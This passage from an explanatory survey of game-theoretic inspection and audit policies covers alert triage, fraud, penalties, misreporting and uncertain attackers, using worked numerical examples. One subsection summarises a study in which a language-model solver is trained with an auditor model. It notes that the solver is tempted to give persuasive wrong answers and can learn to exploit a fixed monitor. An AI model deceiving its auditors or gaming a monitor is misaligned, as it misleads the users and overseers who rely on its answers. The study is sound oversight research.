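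Yan and colleagues repeated the comparison on a public set of 1,000 credit applications, with 100 applicants who could each lie about one of eight purposes for the credit. Five alert types flagged about 494 applications, and budgets ranged from 10 to 250. The policies ranked in much the same order, and the game-theoretic one again reduced losses to zero as the budget grew. The applications are real, but the researchers wrote the alert rules themselves, so the test is better evidence of how the method behaves with a different mix of alerts than of how well it catches fraud.

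### When the attacker can see the queue

All three models have a single round, in which the attacker chooses before the day's alerts arrive. An attacker who has already broken into a network may be able to see how busy the staff are. In the example with caps, he could wait for a busy day and use a type 1 attack, which is then worth 4.57 instead of 2.29.

The defender can respond by changing its policy with the queue length. On a busy day, it does best to inspect four sevenths of the type 1 alerts and one seventh of the type 2 alerts, which makes either attack worth 3.43 to the attacker. On a quiet day, it does best to inspect four of the five type 1 alerts and six of the ten type 2 alerts, which makes either attack worth 1.6. The attacker still prefers busy days, but gains less from waiting for one.

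*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, by Tong, Laszka and colleagues, builds this kind of reaction into a game with many rounds. At the start of each round, the attacker sees the false alerts and knows what the defender inspected before. He then chooses a set of attacks within his budget, and their alerts join the queue. The defender sees only the number of alerts of each type and decides how to divide its inspection budget among the types. An attack fails if the defender inspects any alert it raised.

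With thousands of alerts of several types, there are too many possible queues to specify a response to each, so Tong and colleagues train neural networks instead. The defender's network takes the alert counts as input and outputs the share of the budget for each type, and the attacker's network outputs the probability of each attack. Both are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from the rewards its choices bring. Each is paired with another network that estimates how good its choices are, and these estimates are used to improve it.

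### Training both sides in turn

A defender trained against one fixed attacker would learn only to stop that attacker. Tong and colleagues get around this with a double-oracle loop, which keeps a list of policies for each side and adds to both lists:

1. Find the equilibrium of the game in which each side can use only the policies on its list, mixed at random.
2. Train a new policy for each side that does as well as possible against the other side's mixture.
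3. Add the new policies to the lists and repeat, until neither side can improve noticeably.

The first example, with ten alerts of each type, is small enough to follow by hand.

| Round | Defender's list | Attacker's list | Attacker's payoff | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | type 1 first | type 1 attack | 0 | type 2 attack |
| 2 | type 1 first | type 1 and type 2 attacks | 4 | type 2 first |
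| 3 | type 1 first, type 2 first | type 1 and type 2 attacks | 2.67 | none |

The loop resembles constraint generation, which adds only the attacker's responses. But the defender's choices are also too numerous to list here, so the loop starts with a few choices for each side. In the experiments, it usually ended within 10 rounds and almost always within 15.

As in constraint generation, the loop can stop before it reaches the optimal policy when the best responses are approximate. The main tests have a related weakness, because they measure the defender's loss against an attacker trained by the same algorithm.

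### Tests on network traffic and card fraud

For intrusion detection, Tong and colleagues ran the open-source program Suricata on network traffic containing known attacks, which other researchers had recorded in July 2017. The recording covered only ten desktop computers, so they multiplied the false alerts by 100 to imitate a larger network. For card fraud, they trained their own detector on public transaction data. In both cases they excluded alert types that only attacks had triggered, since a defender should always inspect those.

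| | Intrusion detection | Card fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Alert types | 7 | 3 |
| Kinds of attack | 7 | 3 |
| Average false alerts per half hour | about 91,800 | 96 |
| Inspections per half hour | 500 to 1,500 | 10 to 30 |
| Policies for comparison | equal budget for each type; Suricata's own priorities | equal budget for each type; Laszka and colleagues; Yan and colleagues |
| Reduction in the defender's loss | about 50% against equal budgets | usually at least 25% |
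| Extra loss from misjudging the attacker's budget | about 5% | less than 10% |

Suricata's own priorities did much worse than dividing the budget equally, because they left no inspections for lower-priority alerts. The two types with the highest priority produce about 48,100 false alerts every half hour, so a team with 1,000 inspections uses them all on those two types. Four of the seven attacks, including password guessing and port scans, don't raise alerts of either type, so an attacker who knows the priorities can use those four without any risk.

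In the fraud test, the policies of Laszka and colleagues and of Yan and colleagues sometimes did worse than dividing the budget equally. Tong and colleagues attribute this to the policies planning only one round at a time. Both policies also fix the order of inspection before any alerts arrive. Neither could run on the intrusion data, because the computation grew too large.

The simulated alert counts may have given the new policy some of its advantage. Tong and colleagues drew them from a Poisson distribution, which gives a type averaging 7,200 alerts per half hour a standard deviation of only about 85. The password-guessing attack adds 1,230 alerts of that type, so a defender that watches the queue can notice it from the count alone. Real counts can vary far more. In the hospital logs, alerts about neighbours averaged 114 a day with a standard deviation of 80, whereas a Poisson distribution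 would give about 11.

### Attackers who don't behave as expected

Tong and colleagues also tested two simpler attackers. One spread his budget evenly over the possible attacks, and the other always chose the most damaging attacks his budget allowed. On the network data, the new policy still did clearly better than the alternatives against both.

The fraud results were less one-sided. Against the attacker who went for the most damage, Yan and colleagues' policy beat the new one by 8% with ten inspections and by 13% with 30. But with 30 inspections, an attacker who planned more carefully could raise the loss under Yan and colleagues' policy by nearly 18%, while the new policy held up well. A defender that knows its attackers are crude can gain by using Yan and colleagues' policy, but it risks larger losses if they learn to plan better.

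The defender also has to guess the attacker's budget. In the fraud test, a defender that guessed slightly too low lost less than 3%. Guessing too high led to larger losses, because the defender prepared for attacks that never came and missed chances to stop weaker ones. On the network data, guessing too high was slightly better. Tong and colleagues varied only this budget and left errors in the other inputs, such as the damage from each attack, for later work.

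### Flooding the team with false alerts

Staff can miss an attack because there are too many alerts. Schlenker and colleagues recall that the detection system at the American retailer Target raised alarms during the 2013 attack on its network, but those alarms got lost among all the others. An attacker can try to cause this by setting off harmless alerts.

In the first example, suppose the attacker triggers 20 extra type 1 alerts, so that there are 30 instead of ten. If the defender still starts with type 1 two times in three, it inspects a type 1 attack only two times in nine, and the attack is worth 6.22 instead of 2.67. If the defender knows about the extra alerts, it can start with type 1 every time and reduce the attack's value to 5.33. Randomising can't make up for the time lost to the extra alerts, and the defender would need about 23 inspections a day instead of ten to get back to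 2.67.

Most of the models leave out the possibility that an attacker will deliberately trigger false alerts to use up the team's time. Laszka and colleagues assume that the number of false alerts doesn't depend on what the attacker does, and Schlenker and colleagues fix the numbers in advance. Yan and colleagues discuss manipulation but dismiss it, on the grounds that an employee would lose far more by it than they would gain from a few undetected violations. That is plausible in a hospital, where an employee would have to open hundreds of records under their own name, but much less so for an outsider who can send traffic to a network automatically.

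Tong and colleagues' model allows for some flooding, because the alerts from every attack join the queue and one attack can help hide another. In the network test, a web attack raises only six alerts, of a type that averages 1,600 false alerts. A defender who inspects 100 alerts of that type has about a 32% chance of catching the attack. The attacker's standard budget also allows a simultaneous infiltration attack, which adds 862 alerts of the same type. The defender will almost certainly catch the infiltration, but the chance of catching the web attack falls to about 22%.

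Creating this cover uses up some of the attacker's own budget, and the sudden jump in alerts of that type may prompt the defender to inspect more of them. The model doesn't include low-effort decoys that only raise alerts, although a defender could add them to the list of attacks. It also builds each round's queue only from that round's alerts, so a flood of alerts in one half hour takes no inspection time from the next. A real team's backlog could last for days.

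Before setting any priorities, a defender can reduce the damage from decoys by grouping similar alerts. If staff inspect one alert from each group, 20 identical decoys take up one inspection instead of 20. But the groups can't be too broad, because an attacker who knows that staff open only one alert per group can disguise a real attack as one of the decoys.

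## How do penalties change the number of inspections needed?

In the three-pattern example, an attacker whose case the defender inspects earns nothing, but he loses nothing either, so he may as well try. A penalty gives him a reason not to. Suppose an attack is worth *V* to him if it escapes inspection and earns him a penalty *P* if it doesn't. If the defender inspects such cases with probability *q*, he expects

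(1 − *q*)*V* − *qP*.

He can always get zero by not attacking, so the attack doesn't pay once

*q* ≥ *V* / (*V* + *P*).

If the penalty equals the value of the attack, the defender has to inspect half of the cases. If the penalty is nine times that value, inspecting one case in ten is enough.

### Deterring every attack

Patterns A, B and C have 100, 300 and 600 cases a day, and an uninspected attack is worth 10, 6 and 2 to the attacker, respectively. The condition gives the number of inspections needed to make attacks unprofitable in all three patterns.

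| Penalty | Inspections of A | Inspections of B | Inspections of C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 300 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 50 | 112.5 | 100 | 262.5 |
| 30 | 25 | 50 | 37.5 | 112.5 |
| 100 | about 9 | about 17 | about 12 | about 38 |

The counts include half inspections because they are averages over many days. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduces the number of inspections by 737.5, and raising it from 10 to 30 reduces it by only another 150. Most of the first reduction comes from pattern C, where an attack is worth so little that a one in six chance of losing 10 outweighs it. Once the penalty is far larger than any attack is worth, doubling it roughly halves the number of inspections needed.

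At a penalty of 10 or 30, 100 inspections are too few to deter every attack. The defender's best policy again makes the attacker's best disguises equally attractive. To limit the attacker's payoff to *v*, the defender inspects each pattern with probability (*V* − *v*)/(*V* + *P*). The next table assumes that the defender loses the value of any uninspected attack and gains nothing from the penalty, and that an attacker with equally good options chooses the one the defender prefers.

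| Penalty | Attacker's expected payoff | Pattern he uses | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | A or B | 5 |
| 10 | 2.63 | B | 4.74 |
| 12.6 | 2 | C | 2 |
| 30 | 0.42 | C | 1.90 |
| 34.4 | 0 | none | 0 |

A penalty of 10 nearly halves the attacker's expected gain but hardly helps the defender, because almost four in five attacks still get through. The defender's loss drops mainly when the attacker retreats to pattern C, at a penalty of about 12.6, and when he stops attacking, at about 34.4.

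### When the defender pays for severity

These figures are for a given penalty that doesn't reduce the defender's payoff. In the audit games of Blocki and colleagues, the defender chooses a punishment rate *x* between 0 and 1, which lowers its payoff by *ax* whether or not it catches anyone. They include this loss because harsh fines at a hospital, for example, may make staff fearful and less productive. An attacker expects the same payoff as in a security game, minus *px*, where *p* is the probability that the defender audits his target.

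For a fixed punishment, a linear program finds the best audit probabilities. If the defender also chooses the punishment, the constraints multiply it by the audit probabilities, which makes the problem non-convex. Averaging two policies that meet the constraints can then produce one that doesn't, and a method that improves a policy in small steps can stop before reaching the best one.

The three-pattern example has this difficulty too. Suppose each unit of penalty adds 0.1 to the defender's loss. With 100 inspections, the total loss is 5 without a penalty, 5.74 at a penalty of 10, 3.26 at 12.6, 4.90 at 30 and 3.44 at 34.4. A defender who raised the penalty a little at a time would see the loss grow and would go back to having no penalty, although 12.6 is the best choice.

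It could instead solve the linear program for a long list of evenly spaced punishments. Blocki and colleagues point out that this takes too long when punishment is very costly, because the list must then be extremely fine to keep the error small. Their algorithm relies on the fact that, as in the three-pattern example, every target except the attacker's choice gets either no audits or just enough to make it equally attractive to him. The algorithm works as follows:

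1. Assume that the attacker chooses a particular target.
2. Sort the other targets by their worth to him, and guess where the unaudited ones end and the audited ones begin.
3. Write every audit probability in terms of the punishment, which leaves a formula with one unknown.
4. Find the punishment that maximises the formula by solving polynomial equations.
5. Repeat for every dividing line and every target, and keep the best result.

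The solution can be an irrational number, so the algorithm approximates it to within any error the defender chooses. The algorithm is a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, meaning that its running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem and the precision. Making the error a thousand times smaller requires only about ten more binary digits.

### Inspectors who can't audit everything

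In the first audit game, the defender has one inspection to allocate. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) allows several inspectors, each of whom can audit at most one target from a restricted set. For example, a manager may review only her own staff, and a privacy specialist may not be qualified to check financial records.

The attacker cares only about the total probability that his target is audited, not about which inspector does it. The 2014 method therefore keeps only these totals, instead of a probability for each inspector and target, and adds a limit for each group of inspectors. For example, if only two people can audit a certain three targets, the totals for those targets can't add up to more than 2. Blocki and colleagues prove that any totals within all these limits can be achieved by randomly assigning inspectors to targets.

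In the worst case there are exponentially many limits. There are far fewer if the organisation has only a few types of target, or if auditing is local, as when managers audit their own staff, and in those cases there is again an approximation scheme. In a test with random payoffs, 200 targets and 100 inspectors, dropping the individual probabilities cut the computing time from 234 minutes to 81. The test used a simpler method than the approximation scheme, solving a linear program at each of 200 punishment levels.

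When inspectors specialise, deterrence can also require a higher penalty. At a penalty of 30, the three-pattern example needs a combined 75 inspections of patterns A and B. If the staff who can handle those patterns have time for only 60, the penalty has to rise to about 39, no matter how many people can check C.

The 2014 paper also considers a separate punishment for each target. In the best policy, the punishment is always zero for the target the attacker ends up choosing. The policy is designed so that he chooses that target, and punishing him there would make the other targets more attractive by comparison and also lower the defender's payoff.

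### People who misreport their details

The deterrence condition also applies to people who lie to a classifier about themselves. Estornell and colleagues study an agency that scores applicants partly on details they report, such as a history of drug use. The benefit is worth 1 to everyone. The agency can audit *B* applicants, and anyone it catches lying loses the benefit and pays a fine *c*. A lie that would win the benefit therefore doesn't pay if the chance of an audit is at least

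1 / (1 + *c*),

which is the earlier condition with *V* = 1 and *P* = *c*.

Estornell and colleagues report no experiments. They give one numerical example, in which the agency uses a score threshold and spreads its audits evenly over suspicious reports, meaning those that could conceal a useful lie. With 1,000 applicants, 250 audits and a 60% chance that a report is suspicious, the agency would audit about 42% of some 600 suspicious reports. The fine would then have to be about 1.4 times the value of the benefit to deter lying.

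Scarce benefits, such as housing, go to the *k* highest scores. If the agency spreads its audits evenly over these *k* people, nobody gains by lying when

(1 + *c*)*B* / *k* ≥ 1.

With 100 homes and 20 audits, the fine must be worth at least four times as much as a home to deter lying. The number of applicants doesn't matter, because the agency audits only those who are about to receive a home. With no audits, the agency can keep applicants honest only by ignoring everything they report about themselves.

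These policies can be hard to compute. In the threshold setting, the agency has to know which reports can't contain a lie that helps the applicant, and Estornell and colleagues prove that determining this can be NP-hard. When benefits are scarce, finding the best policy is NP-hard even with four applicants.

Calculating how much a liar gains under the best policy can be even harder. His chance of an audit depends on how many other reports are suspicious, so the agency needs the probability that a random applicant's report is suspicious. Finding this probability can amount to counting every solution of a difficult puzzle, even with two applicants, so an agency may know the best policy without knowing whether it deters anyone. In the threshold setting, the calculation is manageable for several common scoring formulas if the applicants' details follow a simple distribution, and random sampling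 can give a good estimate in other cases.

### When everyone lies at once

Estornell and colleagues' condition for honesty is that no single person gains by lying while everyone else tells the truth. If many people lie together, each is less likely to face an audit.

In an example from Das and colleagues, there are two payments, 1 and 2, and half of the applicants are entitled to each. Anyone audited after falsely claiming 2 pays 4. Suppose there are 200 applicants and the agency audits 40 claims for 2. If everyone is honest, there are 100 such claims, so the agency audits 40% of them. A liar then expects 2 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.4, less than the 1 he could get honestly. If everyone claims 2, the agency audits only 20% of the claims, and a liar expects 1.2. Universal honesty and universal lying are therefore both stable.

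Das and colleagues assume that the applicants settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency, and they look for the policy that guarantees the agency the best outcome in that case. This is the opposite of the convention that attackers break ties in the defender's favor.

A non-adaptive policy fixes the audit probability for each claim before any reports arrive. It suits an agency that can pay for as many audits as it needs. In the example, applicants entitled to 1 all lie if the agency audits fewer than 25% of the claims for 2, and none lie if it audits more. At exactly 25% they are indifferent. With audits costing 1 each, the agency gets almost 1.88 per applicant just above 25%, but only 0.25 at exactly 25% if they all lie, so it should audit slightly more than 25%. As with the bank that had to break ties itself, no policy is the best, so the algorithm for this setting finds one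 whose guarantee is within a chosen margin of the best possible.

An adaptive policy sets the probabilities after the agency sees how many people made each claim. Das and colleagues use one when the agency has a fixed number of audits. They first compare the budget with

number of applicants × (highest payment − second-highest payment) / penalty for falsely claiming the highest.

In the example this is 200 × 1/4 = 50. With 50 audits or fewer, everyone claiming 2 is an equilibrium whatever the agency does. With a larger budget, the agency can proceed in three steps:

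1. List the outcomes in which everyone entitled to less than some amount makes the same false claim and everyone else is honest. With *m* payment levels there are roughly *m*² of these.
2. For each outcome, find the audit probabilities that sustain it within the budget and give the agency the most. Keep the best outcome.
3. Announce those probabilities for use when the reports match that outcome. If they don't match and too many people claim the highest payment, spend the whole budget on those claims. Otherwise, audit nobody.

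The last step makes every other outcome unstable. In the example, an agency with 60 audits that wants honest reports will audit 25 of the 100 claims for 2. If everyone claimed 2, the agency would use all 60 audits, the chance of an audit would be 30%, and a lie would be worth only 0.8. The agency needs the other 35 audits as a reserve, even though it doesn't expect to make them.

If the agency pays for each audit instead, adaptive policies offer no better guarantee than non-adaptive ones, provided that penalties don't grow proportionally faster than payments. The best policy may also tolerate lying. In simulations with three payment levels, when most people were entitled to the highest payment, the agency did best by letting everyone claim it and saving the cost of audits.

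Das and colleagues also prove that a higher penalty never makes the agency or society worse off. If the penalty doubles, the agency can halve its audits and liars still face the same expected loss. The agency collects the same expected amount from them and pays for fewer audits. They mention Virginia's charge for evading a road toll, which is the unpaid toll plus a fee of up to $100. With the full fee, auditing fewer than one driver in twenty would be enough to make evading a $5 toll unprofitable.

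### Faking a feature or earning it

Some applicants can meet a classifier's requirements honestly, which makes them easier to deter from faking. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) study a firm that chooses a scoring rule, a penalty up to a cap, and a detection probability for each feature that people can fake.

In one example, acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant and getting caught is worth −1, so an applicant who is caught loses 2. He can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, inflate his reported assets at a cost of 0.2, or inflate his reported income at a cost of 0.3. If the firm detects 5% of inflated reports, inflating his assets costs him 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so he does that. If it detects 40%, inflating his assets costs 0.2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.0 on average, so he earns the credential instead.

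Faking doesn't pay once

detection probability × loss from getting caught ≥ saving from faking.

Faking assets saves the applicant 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the firm has to detect 20% of those fakes. If he had no honest route, faking would gain him 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the firm would have to detect 40%. A cheaper honest route can therefore replace some inspections. If faking cost nothing and there were no honest route, the rule would reduce to the original condition, *q*(*V* + *P*) ≥ *V*.

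An applicant who can fake either income or assets will keep cheating until the firm checks both often enough. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that choosing which combination of features to check is NP-hard when there are many features and the inspection budget is fixed. The problem becomes tractable if the firm aims to deter cheating and can pay for each additional inspection instead of staying within a fixed budget. The difficulty comes from having both overlapping ways to cheat and a hard cap on inspections, as most inspection teams do.

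### Can severe penalties replace inspections?

Considering only the deterrence condition, higher penalties can reduce the number of inspections needed. In the three-pattern example, a penalty of 4,000 would deter every attack with about one inspection a day. Blocki and colleagues trace the economic analysis of this trade-off to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime and punishment. Raising penalties instead of inspecting more is most tempting where inspections are expensive. Jalota, Tsao and Pavone (2026), in *Combatting Misreporting Fraud in Government Benefits Programs*, note that auditing a benefit claim often costs about as much as the benefit itself.

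But the law may limit the penalty, and a person can't pay more than he has. The defender also has to identify the attacker. A hospital knows which employee opened a record, but a bank that blocks a payment may never learn who made it. If only one blocked attacker in ten faces a penalty of 30, the penalty deters no more than a penalty of 3 that every blocked attacker faces, and the three-pattern example needs about 517 inspections instead of 112.5. People also differ in how much they have to lose. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a uniform audit rate first deters those with the most to lose, and that the best rate often leaves some of the others cheating.

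Inspectors also miss attacks. If they recognise only four in five of the attacks they inspect, the defender needs a quarter more inspections to deter the same attacks, or about 328 instead of 262.5 at a penalty of 10. This is one argument for penalties, because with a penalty of 2.5 or more, even these inspectors can deter an attack as A if they inspect every case.

The most serious objection to harsher penalties is that inspectors sometimes accuse innocent people. Once the policy deters every attack, everyone they inspect is innocent. Suppose they wrongly punish 1% of those people. At a penalty of 10, about 2.6 innocent people a day bear penalties totaling 26. At a penalty of 100, the number falls to about 0.4 people a day, but their penalties total 38. Harsher penalties therefore require fewer inspections, but they don't reduce the total burden on innocent people, and they concentrate it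 on fewer of them.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also assume that doubling the penalty more than doubles the harm. The table applies their formulas to invented numbers. Half of 1,000 applicants are honest and qualified, and the firm wrongly flags them at a tenth of the rate at which it catches fakes. Each wrongly flagged person costs the firm 1, each percentage point of detection costs it 1.5, and the harm to a wrongly flagged person is a quarter of the square of their loss. All three policies deter a fake that saves 0.4.

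| Loss from getting caught | Detection probability | Honest people flagged | Harm to them | Cost to the firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 4 | 10% | 5 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 10 | 4% | 2 | 50 | 8 | 58 |

Cheaters respond only to the product of the first two columns, which is 0.4 in every row. A firm that ignores harm to honest people prefers the harshest penalty allowed, because that requires the least detection. A planner who counts everyone's losses prefers the middle row. If faking became twice as profitable, the planner would double the detection probability and leave the penalty unchanged.

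This conclusion depends on how harm grows with the loss. If harm were proportional to the loss, total harm would be the same in every row, and the planner would also choose the harshest penalty. Detecting more fakes than deterrence requires doesn't help either, since nobody is left to deter and the extra checks fall on honest applicants. If the firm adds enough extra checks, qualified people stop applying.

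The models differ in how many of these facts they include.

| Model | Mistakes by inspectors | Limit on the penalty | Who bears the cost of penalties, apart from the guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocki and colleagues, both papers | none | yes | the defender |
| Estornell and colleagues | none | fixed fine | nobody |
| Das and colleagues | none | fixed in advance | nobody |
| Jalota and colleagues | none | fixed fine | nobody |
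| Ebrahimi and Franceschetti | missed fakes and false accusations | yes | honest applicants |

In Das and colleagues' model, higher penalties never hurt, because only liars pay them. They leave unreliable audits to future work. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti include false accusations, but in that part of their analysis the firm pays for detection and has no fixed inspection budget. A team that could detect only 4% of fakes couldn't choose the planner's 10%, so it would have to impose the harshest penalty in the table or let some people cheat.

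## What if the attacker's aims are unknown or the defender cannot commit?

The policies so far assume that the defender keeps to its announced probabilities and knows what an attack is worth to the attacker. A small inspection game shows what happens when the first assumption fails. An attacker decides whether to violate a rule, and a defender decides whether to inspect him. The attacker gains 4 if he violates the rule undetected and loses 12 if he is caught. The defender loses 1 if it inspects and 10 if it misses a violation.

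| | Attacker complies | Attacker violates |
|---|---|---|
| Defender inspects | defender loses 1, attacker gets 0 | defender loses 1, attacker loses 12 |
| Defender doesn't inspect | both get 0 | defender loses 10, attacker gains 4 |

Without commitment, both sides randomise in the only equilibrium. If the defender always inspected, the attacker would comply and the inspections would be wasted, but if it never inspected, he would always violate. In equilibrium, the defender inspects 25% of the time, because a violation is then worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 12 = 0 to the attacker. The attacker violates 10% of the time, because the defender then loses 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average if it doesn't inspect, the same as if it does.

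A defender that can commit to the same 25% inspection rate does much better. The attacker is still indifferent, but he complies if he breaks ties in the defender's favour. The defender's only loss then comes from inspections and averages 0.25.

Commitment also determines whether a harsher penalty helps. If the penalty rises from 12 to 36, the defender needs to inspect only 10% of the time to deter the attacker. A defender that can commit cuts its loss to 0.1. A defender that can't commit also cuts its inspections to 10%, but the attacker still violates 10% of the time and the defender still loses 1. With fewer inspections, violations get through in 9% of cases instead of 7.5%.

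Without commitment, the violation rate depends on the defender's payoffs, because it has to be just high enough to make inspecting worthwhile. The rate would halve to 5% if inspections cost half as much, or if inspectors were paid a bonus of 10 for each violation they catch.

As in the password example, commitment helps because the penalty doesn't benefit the defender. If the defender instead lost 4 for each violation it missed and gained 12 for each one it caught, it would lose 0.25 with or without commitment.

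A defender with a fixed team of inspectors is still tempted to deviate from its commitment. The bank that inspects large purchases 75% of the time can't save money by leaving its one daily inspection unused, but once the fraudster has settled on small purchases, the bank would like to use that inspection on one of them.

### Training one model to audit another

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to two language models trained together. A solver answers questions, and an auditor decides whether to check each answer. Standard training can give the solver an incentive to offer a persuasive wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The developers want correct answers with few audits, but can influence both models only through the rewards they set.

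In the basic model, the solver gets one reward if its answer passes an audit or nobody audits it, and a lower reward if an audit finds it wrong. It also gets an extra payoff, the temptation, from misbehaving. The auditor earns a reward for each catch, loses something for each false accusation, and pays for every audit. The equilibrium is

audit probability = temptation / (reward for passing − reward for failing),

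probability of good behaviour = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-accusation cost).

These formulas give the small game's 25% inspections and 10% violations when the temptation is 4, the gap between the solver's two rewards is 16, the catch reward is 10, an audit costs 1 and false accusations cost nothing. The penalty for failing appears only in the first formula, so a harsher penalty reduces auditing but doesn't change the solver's behaviour. The second formula contains only the auditor's payoffs. If a false accusation cost the auditor 2, the auditor would be less willing to audit, and violations would rise from 10% to 25%.

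A developer could commit by writing a fixed audit rate into the training program. Agarwal and colleagues want the auditor to learn as well, because a solver can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a monitor that never changes. They point out that the mixed equilibrium is not generally stable when both models learn gradually. They therefore add a controller that changes the rewards during training to keep the pair close to good behaviour with little auditing, a combination that isn't an equilibrium under ordinary fixed rewards.

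In the experiment, the solver wrote Python code or abstained, and the auditor tried to write a test that the code would fail. Both were copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model for programming. The controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had worked well but still trying the others. Researchers measured the share of all samples in which the solver submitted wrong code.

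With the controller, this share fell from 61.9% to 28.6% over 80 rounds of training. Two versions with fixed rewards ended at 59.8% and 60.8%, and a solver trained without an auditor ended at 62.2%. On 400 problems from a separate benchmark, the solver trained with the controller submitted wrong code 56.8% of the time, compared with 84.0% for one of the fixed-reward versions.

Part of the improvement on the separate benchmark came from abstaining. The solver was right more often when it answered, but it solved fewer of the 400 problems overall than that fixed-reward version. It also scored below the original model on the researchers' own measure, which gives little credit for abstaining. Each method had only one training run, so chance may explain some of the differences. The main comparison varies how rewards are set and doesn't isolate the effect of a harsher penalty, so the claim that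 penalties reduce auditing rests on the equilibrium formula.

### Several types of attacker

A defender that can commit may still not know which attacker it faces. In the three-pattern example, the best policy with 100 inspections limits the ordinary attacker to 5, but a second attacker who can use only pattern C can get 8.

Whether the defender should change this policy depends on how likely it is to face each attacker. Lowering the ordinary attacker's payoff by one point takes 60 inspections, and lowering the second attacker's takes 75. The defender should therefore move inspections to C only if the second attacker is more than 1.25 times as likely as the ordinary one, which means he accounts for more than about 56% of attacks. If he accounts for 80%, the best policy inspects 40 A cases and 60 C cases. The ordinary attacker's payoff rises to 6, the second attacker's falls to 7.2, and the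 average payoff across attacks falls from 7.4 to 6.96.

Loiseau and Roussillon study this problem as a Bayesian game, in which the defender knows the possible types of attacker and the probability of each, but not which type it faces. Each type has its own gain from every undetected attack and its own loss from every detected one. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and vice versa. To discourage the defender from flagging too much, the model penalizes each false alarm instead of setting an inspection budget.

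The best policy has a simple form:

1. Choose the most that each type of attacker may expect to gain.
2. For each pattern, work out the flagging probability needed to hold each type to that limit. For a type that gains *U* if undetected, loses *P* if detected and may expect at most *G*, this is (*U* − *G*)/(*U* + *P*).
3. Flag the pattern with the highest of these probabilities, or never if they are all negative. A lower probability would let some type exceed its limit, and a higher one would only add false alarms.

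In the example, with limits of 6 and 7.2 and no penalty, the defender must flag A with 40% probability because of the ordinary attacker, but need not flag B or C. The second attacker makes it necessary to flag C with 10% probability. The defender can achieve these probabilities by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and flagging every pattern whose required probability is at least that number. A draw of 0.05 flags A and C, a draw of 0.3 flags only A, and a draw above 0.4 flags nothing.

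Each draw therefore produces a classifier that thresholds the required probability rather than a suspicion score or the attacker's reward. C ranks above B here, although an ordinary attacker would gain three times as much from B. If every type's payoffs are linear in the features, the rule is equivalent to running one linear classifier for each type and flagging a case if any of them flags it.

### Learning the limits from data

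The defender only has to find the limit on each attacker type's gain. With five types and 20 features, it needs five numbers instead of about a million flagging probabilities. Loiseau and Roussillon find these limits by minimising the average loss over a sample of labelled cases. They prove that the probability of finding an exactly optimal policy approaches 1 exponentially as the sample grows, although the rate can be slow. The defender doesn't have to know in advance how common attacks are, how often each type appears or what normal traffic looks like.

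The defender can also learn the limits while the system is running. After each case, it finds out whether the case was an attack and of what type, then adjusts the limits slightly. Its extra loss is measured against the best fixed policy, allowing for how attackers would have responded to that policy. The bound on this extra loss grows with the square root of the number of cases and doesn't depend on the number of possible patterns.

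Loiseau and Roussillon's example uses 284,807 card payments made in Europe in September 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They replace each recorded fraud with a simulated fraudster who can choose any amount. The fraudster gains that amount if the bank misses the fraud and nothing if the bank flags it. A false alarm costs the bank a fixed fraction of the payment.

| Cost of a false alarm | Chance of flagging a €700 payment | Fraudster's implied expected gain |
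|---|---|---|
| 0.6% of the payment | about 90% | about €70 |
| 7.4% of the payment | about 10% | about €630 |

The last column follows from the formula, since each policy flags a payment of *A* euros with probability 1 − *G*/*A*. The largest payment in the data is €25,691, so even the more lenient policy removes about 97.5% of what a fraudster could get without checks. It flags the largest payments almost every time and never flags payments below about €630.

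These policies were calculated, not tested on real fraudsters. The example uses only the payment amount and one type of attacker, so it shows the shape of the policy but not the effect of uncertainty about the attacker's aims. It also doesn't limit how many payments the bank can flag.

As in the model of Dritsoula and colleagues, the defender gains nothing by committing first. But it needs a complete list of attacker types and each type's payoffs. An attacker whose aim isn't on the list could prefer a pattern the defender never flags.

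### Forecasting the attacker instead of solving a game

Adversarial risk analysis represents the defender's own uncertainty as a probability distribution over what the attacker will do under each policy. An analyst can build this distribution by describing the attacker's decision, assigning probabilities to the unknown parts, and simulating many attackers. The defender then picks the policy with the lowest expected loss. This approach does not require the common knowledge assumed in a Bayesian game, where both sides know the possible types and their probabilities, and each knows that the other knows.

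In the small inspection game, suppose the defender doesn't know that a missed violation is worth 4 to the attacker. It believes that any value between 2 and 6 is equally likely and that the attacker will see the inspection rate. The 25% rate, which is enough to deter an attacker with the average gain of 4, now deters only half of the possible attackers. The defender's expected loss is 4, of which 0.25 comes from inspections and 3.75 from missed violations. If it inspects a third of the time instead, even an attacker with a gain of 6 has no reason to violate, and the expected loss falls to 0.33.

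The distribution can also include attackers who don't weigh their chances of being caught. If a few will violate whatever the inspection rate is, the defender should still inspect a third of the time, which deters everyone else. Once they make up more than one in ten attackers, the defender should inspect every case, because inspection prevents the damage even when it doesn't deter the attacker. Loiseau and Roussillon note that changing the false-alarm costs lets their game also include attackers who follow a fixed rule.

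This approach requires the defender to supply the distribution, which is a weakness because the best policy can be sensitive to it. If gains actually range from 2 to 8, a third of the attackers will violate despite the higher inspection rate, and the defender's loss will be 2.56 instead of 0.33.

The attacker's response is harder to predict when he can't see the defender's policy. His choice then depends on what he expects the defender to do, which may depend on what he thinks the defender expects of him. The analyst has to end this chain of guesses somewhere with an assumption. Assuming common knowledge avoids the chain, but it also means assuming that the two sides agree about the game.

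### Repetition as a substitute for commitment

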